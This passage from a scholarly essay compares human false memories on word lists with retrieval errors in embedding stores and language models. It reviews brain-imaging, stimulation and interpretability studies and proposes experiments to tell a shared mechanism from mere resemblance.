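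This test rules out descriptions that are too coarse or too fine. "Something makes the memory harder to retrieve" is too coarse because it treats adding a competitor and damaging the memory as the same change, although removing the competitor would reverse only the first. A description that names individual neurons is too fine if swapping one for another makes no difference. "Related memories compete for retrieval" would have the right level of detail if adding related memories, removing them and making them less similar changed errors in corresponding ways in people and in the model.

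The choice still depends on which effects a researcher wants to explain. Two clocks may share a mechanism for keeping time but not for sounding an alarm. Researchers also have to decide which intervention on the brain corresponds to which intervention on the model before they see the results, because otherwise they could make almost any two systems match. At least some interventions must change internal parts, because changing only the study list or the question tests behaviour, and different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.

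### When a constraint implies a mechanism

Two systems can share both a mechanism and a constraint. Sharing a mechanism guarantees that they share a constraint when the constraint follows from the parts and organisation they have in common. For example, the lure theorem's conclusion holds for any two memories that are organised as the theorem requires and in which the lure lies where it requires. A constraint that depends on finer details may apply to only one of the systems, just as only one of the clocks needs winding.

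The reverse inference, from a shared constraint to a shared mechanism, holds only if no other mechanism could satisfy the constraint and still perform the task. Cao and Yamins use their contravariance principle to argue that hard tasks come close to meeting this condition. The strawberry example is at the opposite extreme, since every way of handing out the strawberries whole fails, so we can't tell from the failure which way the mother tried.

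The lure theorem lies between these extremes. It applies however a memory calculates its scores, so it is not evidence that people and embedding stores calculate them in the same way. But its premises do require one query for all the words, a score that adds up products, and a threshold. If researchers showed that human recognition is organised this way, people and the store would share a mechanism at that coarse level. Researchers would have to test those premises in people, because a similar rate of false alarms could arise without them.

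## Experiments that could separate mechanism from resemblance

Only experiments can show whether human recognition meets the premises of the lure theorem, and they are most useful when the four views predict different results. Average error rates seldom distinguish the views. *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation* describes a network that learned which words occur together in simple stories. The network also produced related words that were not on the study lists, although it reconstructs a list rather than finding the closest stored item. Researchers can learn more from how errors vary across lists and from changes that make the errors more or less common.

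### Which lists mislead people most

In 2001, Henry Roediger, Kathleen McDermott and two colleagues analysed 55 word lists, nearly all built in the same way from the common associates of a lure, a word left off the list. Some lists led people to recall the lure far more often than others. After studying the list for "window", 65 per cent of people recalled "window", but only 1 per cent recalled "bitter" after studying its list.

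The best predictor was backward associative strength. To measure it, psychologists give people a word from the list, ask for the first word that comes to mind, and count how often the answer is the lure. The average for the "sleep" list was 43 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for the "bitter" list. Across the 55 lists, this measure correlated at 0.73 with false recall and 0.43 with false recognition. People also falsely recalled the lure less often on lists they remembered more accurately.

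Association in the other direction, from the lure to the list words, did not predict false recall. Its average strength was between 5 and 6 per cent for both "sweet" and "bitter", yet 54 per cent of people falsely recalled "sweet". Cosine similarity between two words, such as "bed" and "sleep", is the same in both directions. A model's retrieval rule could add a direction, for instance by dividing each word's score by the total for its competitors, but the model's errors would then depend on that rule as well as on the geometry.

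Barman and colleagues plot the similarity of each lure to its list, but they compare only the average false alarm rate with human data. For the four lists whose scores they print, the 2001 data allow a closer comparison:

| Lure | Similarity in the model | People who falsely recognised it | People who falsely recalled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough | 0.819 | 83% | 53% |
| Sleep | 0.821 | 80% | 61% |
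| Needle | 0.830 | 68% | 52% |
| Sweet | 0.835 | 78% | 54% |

At a threshold of 0.82, the model rejects only "rough", the lure that people accepted most often. Four lists are far too few to count against the theory, especially since all four mislead most people. A proper test would include weak lists such as the one for "king", a lure that only 27 per cent of people falsely recognised.

*Hands-on false memories* (Gatti, Marelli and colleagues, 2022) tested whether similarity, measured with word embeddings learned from Italian web pages, predicts individual errors. Seventy-one students studied 12 lists and then judged 48 studied words, 12 lures, 24 weakly related words and 12 unrelated ones by moving a mouse towards "old" or "new". The more similar a new word was to its list, the more often students called it old. When they correctly rejected a new word, the mouse strayed further towards "old"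 on the way if the word was more similar to its list.

These results show that similarity has a graded effect on people's decisions, as the geometric view predicts. But the analysis pooled the lures with weakly related and unrelated words, so a measure that only separated those three groups would also have predicted the errors. The results therefore do not show that similarity explains why some lists mislead people more than others.

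Gatti and colleagues prefer embeddings to association norms because the norms are themselves human behaviour. If one mental process makes people answer "bed" with "sleep" and also makes them falsely remember "sleep", the answer predicts the false memory without explaining it. In the group's earlier work, however, embedding similarity correlated at 0.50 with backward associative strength, which is calculated from association norms.

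Invented words could help to separate shared mechanism from resemblance. *False memories from nowhere* (Gatti, Petilli and colleagues, 2025) reports that people falsely recognise such words. People cannot have learned to associate an invented word with a real one such as "bed", although parts of it may remind them of real words.

### False memories and activity in the temporal pole

The geometric view also needs evidence that related words produce similar patterns of brain activity, and that this similarity leads to errors. Chadwick, Anjum and colleagues looked for both in *Semantic representations in the temporal pole predict false memories* (2016). They scanned 18 people as they read 40 lures and four words from each lure's list. The words came in random order, but never two in a row from the same list. Participants saw each word four times and judged only whether it was more closely related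 to natural or manmade things.

For each list, the researchers measured how closely the activity pattern for the lure matched the pattern shared by its four list words. They then searched the brain for regions where this overlap was greatest for the lists with the highest rates of false recognition. Those rates came from the published norms, which were measured in other people. They found one such region, in the left temporal pole, at the front tip of the temporal lobe. The relationship remained after they controlled for word frequency, the words' visual similarity and the natural-or-manmade judgements.

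The same 18 people had taken a recognition test on the lists between 21 and 239 days before the scan. The overlap in a person's temporal pole predicted that person's confident false memories better than it predicted anyone else's, even after the researchers removed the effect of the published rates. An ordinary embedding model has one set of similarities for everyone, so any match with it is incomplete.

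This is the most direct evidence that the human brain meets a premise of the geometric view, but it is correlational. Chadwick and colleagues did not control for associative strength, so associations between words could explain both the overlap and the errors. *Towards a unified theory of false memory for similar episodes* traces the errors to such associations combined with a failure to check where a memory came from.

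The location is also less certain than the title suggests. To estimate the strength of the relationship fairly, the researchers chose the 200 most predictive voxels (small blocks of brain tissue) using data from everyone except the person they were testing. On average, only about 25 of the 200 lay in the temporal pole.

### Stimulating the brain and disabling parts of a model

If overlap in the temporal lobe causes false memories, changing activity there should change how often they occur. *Temporal Lobe Cortical Electrical Stimulation during the Encoding and Retrieval Phase Reduces False Memories* (Boggio and colleagues, 2009) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers applied slow magnetic pulses to the anterior temporal lobe between study and test. After the pulses, people had 36 per cent fewer false memories than after sham stimulation, and their memory for studied words did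 not change.

This result helps choose between the two ways Barman and colleagues scored recognition. Suppose a list has 15 words, and stimulation lowers the cosine similarity of every pair of words, including pairs with the lure, from 0.6 to 0.3.

| Comparison | Studied words before | Lure before | Studied words after | Lure after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the closest stored copy | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
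| With the average of the list | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.51 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the closest-copy rule accepts everything before stimulation and rejects only the lure afterwards. The average rule, with a threshold of 0.75, also accepts everything before stimulation but rejects everything afterwards. The magnetic stimulation experiment therefore favours the closest-copy rule, which also fits Gatti and colleagues' finding that similarity had no detectable effect on recognition of studied words. But Chadwick and colleagues found that people remembered studied words better when neural overlap was greater. That fits the average rule, so people may use both kinds of comparison.

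Nobody can yet say that stimulation works by reducing overlap. According to *False memories in forensic psychology*, a weak anodal electric current over the left anterior temporal lobe also reduced false memories in experiments. Researchers usually expect anodal current to make neurons more excitable and slow magnetic pulses to make them less excitable, so it is unclear why both should have the same effect. *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation Over the Right Anterior Temporal Lobe Does Not Modulate False Recognition* found no change from stimulating the other side of the brain.

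The shared-algorithm view can be tested on a different component, induction heads. Switching them off disrupts the step from one remembered item to its neighbour, as does damage to the medial temporal lobe. If the two correspond, the same abilities would also have to survive in both cases, but it is hard to make the damage comparable. Bajaj and colleagues found that removing induction heads from only the upper or lower half of a model's layers had less effect than removing the same number from throughout the model. Because induction heads are so widely distributed, a lesion in one part of the brain has no obvious equivalent in the model.

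### Why internal evidence can mislead

Researchers often compare a model with a brain by measuring how similarly each responds to the two items in every pair, then correlating the two sets of similarities. A high correlation can come from coarse features alone. Suppose the items are 20 animals and 20 tools. In both systems, pairs from the same category have an average similarity of 0.7, and mixed pairs 0.1. Individual pairs vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.1, but this variation is unrelated between the two systems. The correlation is still about 0.90, even though the systems share only the distinction between animals and tools and no finer structure, such as whether a dog is more like a wolf or a cat.

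Chadwick and colleagues' method is less vulnerable to this problem because they compared differences between lists with differences in how often the lists mislead people. But even a detailed match between representations does not show what the system does with them.

Studying the operations directly has its own difficulty, as Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) demonstrate in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several algorithms can compute this. One checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another checks separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first".

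The researchers found 85 parts of the network that could each do the whole task alone. On average, each part had about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logical steps. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for units that might carry out each algorithm's steps. To test a match, they replaced those units' activity with the activity the same units had for a different input, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with a total of 159 different ways to match their steps to units.

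Larger networks had more interpretations. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number found by the first method rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had only one interpretation. But training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of interpretations, up to about four functions. This reduction fits the contravariance principle.

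Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these networks are tiny compared with language models, so the problem may be less severe in practice. But the problem still affects the comparison between attention heads and CMR, the model of recall based on a drifting context. If several algorithms fit the same heads, a good fit to CMR does not show that the heads carry out CMR's steps. Researchers can reduce the uncertainty by testing a proposed correspondence with interventions they did not use to find it. Méloux and colleagues also suggest stricter criteria that account for the parts an explanation leaves out, and they doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough.

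### Making the same changes in people and models

Earlier experiments varied competition or delay in people and in models, but with different materials and measures. A matched experiment would give people and models the same items, with 0, 10 or 40 competitors. The competitors would be either similar or dissimilar to the targets, and the test would come after ten minutes, a day or a week, making 15 conditions in total. The researchers could fit the model's noise, decay rate and threshold to the three conditions without competitors, then use those values to predict the results of the other 12.

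*From vector spaces to DRM lists* (Petilli, Marelli and colleagues, 2024) presents software that would make this easier. It builds false-memory lists from any set of embeddings, including those of images or sounds, so researchers can choose beforehand how similar the new items are to the studied ones. Unfamiliar images would be useful here because people have fewer existing memories that could compete with them.

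If competition works in people as it does in an embedding store, similar competitors should cause more forgetting than dissimilar ones, and by about the predicted amount. Equal forgetting from both would count against the geometric view and suggest that new learning disrupts memory in a more general way. To test the shared-algorithm view, experimenters could also change the context between study and test while keeping the competitors the same. If this changed neither recall nor its order, retrieval by context would be a poor explanation.

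To test the environmental view, researchers need to control what a system has learned to expect. They could train two small language models, each on a different text. The texts would share the same words and topics but differ in how quickly the odds of a topic returning fall with the distance since its last mention. The odds could fall as distance to the power of −0.3 in the first text and −0.9 in the second. After 100 sentences, they would then be 25 per cent of their one-sentence value in the first text and 1.6 per cent in the second. The models should be small because larger ones may remember everything, as Llama nearly did in Salvatore and colleagues' experiments.

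The researchers would then test each model's recall on both kinds of text. The environmental view predicts that forgetting depends mainly on the training text, so the second model should forget more steeply on either test. In the geometric formula, b = β(1 − α), forgetting depends on how quickly competitors arrive after an item, and therefore on the test text. If β is 1 and related topics compete, b should be about 0.7 on the first kind of text and 0.1 on the second, whichever text the model trained on. The researchers would have to check that the two models' embeddings were equally crowded, and test recall directly instead of relying on next-word predictions.

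Researchers cannot control a person's lifetime of experience, but they could have people practise for several weeks on a task in which old items become useful again either often or rarely. If this practice did not change how people forgot a new set of items, proponents of the environmental view could still attribute forgetting to a lifetime of earlier experience or to evolution, but their view would then be much harder to test.

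The table summarises what each view predicts, and what researchers have found so far.

| Test | Shared geometry | Shared environment | Shared algorithm | Superficial resemblance | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank lists by how often they mislead people | The closest lures mislead most | Lures that the list words make likely in ordinary text mislead most | Errors depend on which words people studied together | The model matches the average but not the ranking | Association predicts the ranking; similarity predicts errors across mixed types of new word |
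| Vary competitors and delay separately | Similar competitors make forgetting steeper | Expected usefulness determines the steepness | A change of context impairs recall | A model with fixed settings fails in new conditions | Separate experiments on people and models |
| Change how topics recur in training | Forgetting follows the test text | Forgetting follows the training text | The steps of retrieval stay the same | People and models change differently | Training demands alter recency in small models |
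| Disrupt a component | Less overlap causes fewer false memories | No specific prediction | Steps between neighbours fail but other recall survives | The pattern of damage differs | Stimulation reduces false memories; lesions and ablations disrupt steps between neighbours |

### The list test worked through

The word-list test is the easiest to run because the lists and much of the human data already exist. Researchers would choose an embedding model and a scoring rule in advance, calculate how similar each of the 55 lures is to its list, and compare the results with human false recognition. New participants should take the recognition test without recalling the lists first, since recalling a word can make people more likely to recognise it later.

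To support the geometric view, similarity would have to correlate with false recognition more strongly than its overlap with association predicts. Similarity correlates with associative strength at about 0.50, and associative strength correlates with false recognition at 0.43. If similarity mattered only because it partly measures association, its correlation with false recognition should be about 0.50 × 0.43, or 0.22. With 55 lists, an observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.27 to 0.68, which excludes 0.22. With only the 24 lists that Barman and colleagues used, the interval would be 0.12 to 0.75, which includes it.

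New lists could then separate the predictors by including some lures that are similar in meaning to the list words but not common associates of them, and others that are strong associates with little similarity in meaning, as "web" is for "spider". If people falsely remembered only the associates, that would count against the geometric view. If they falsely remembered only the similar lures, that would count against the environmental view, at least the version that explains false memories by how likely a word is in its context.

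The shared-algorithm view also predicts that timing matters. An experiment could test this by having people study all the words about sleep together in one condition and scattered among other lists in another. A store that compares a lure with each stored word would give the lure the same score in both conditions. The article on stimulating the right temporal lobe cites earlier findings that studying related words in blocks can increase false memories, which counts against this simple store.

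Retrieval by context could explain the blocking effect, because words studied together share a context, but so could activation that builds up over related words. Brain recordings may help separate these explanations. *Hippocampal activity predicts contextual misattribution of false memories* reports that, just before people recall a word, low-frequency activity in the hippocampus reflects how similar the current context is to the one they are retrieving. If false memories differed between blocked and scattered lists but this activity did not, that would count against the context explanation.

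If a model with fixed settings predicted the ranking of new lists and the effects of similarity and timing, that would be strong evidence against the sceptical view, because such success would be unlikely if people and the model made the error for unrelated reasons. It would not show whether neural overlap causes the error in people. To test that, researchers could measure the overlap for each list before and after stimulation. If overlap is the cause, false memories should fall most for the lists whose overlap falls most. If false memories became rarer while overlap stayed the same, stimulation must have worked in some other way.
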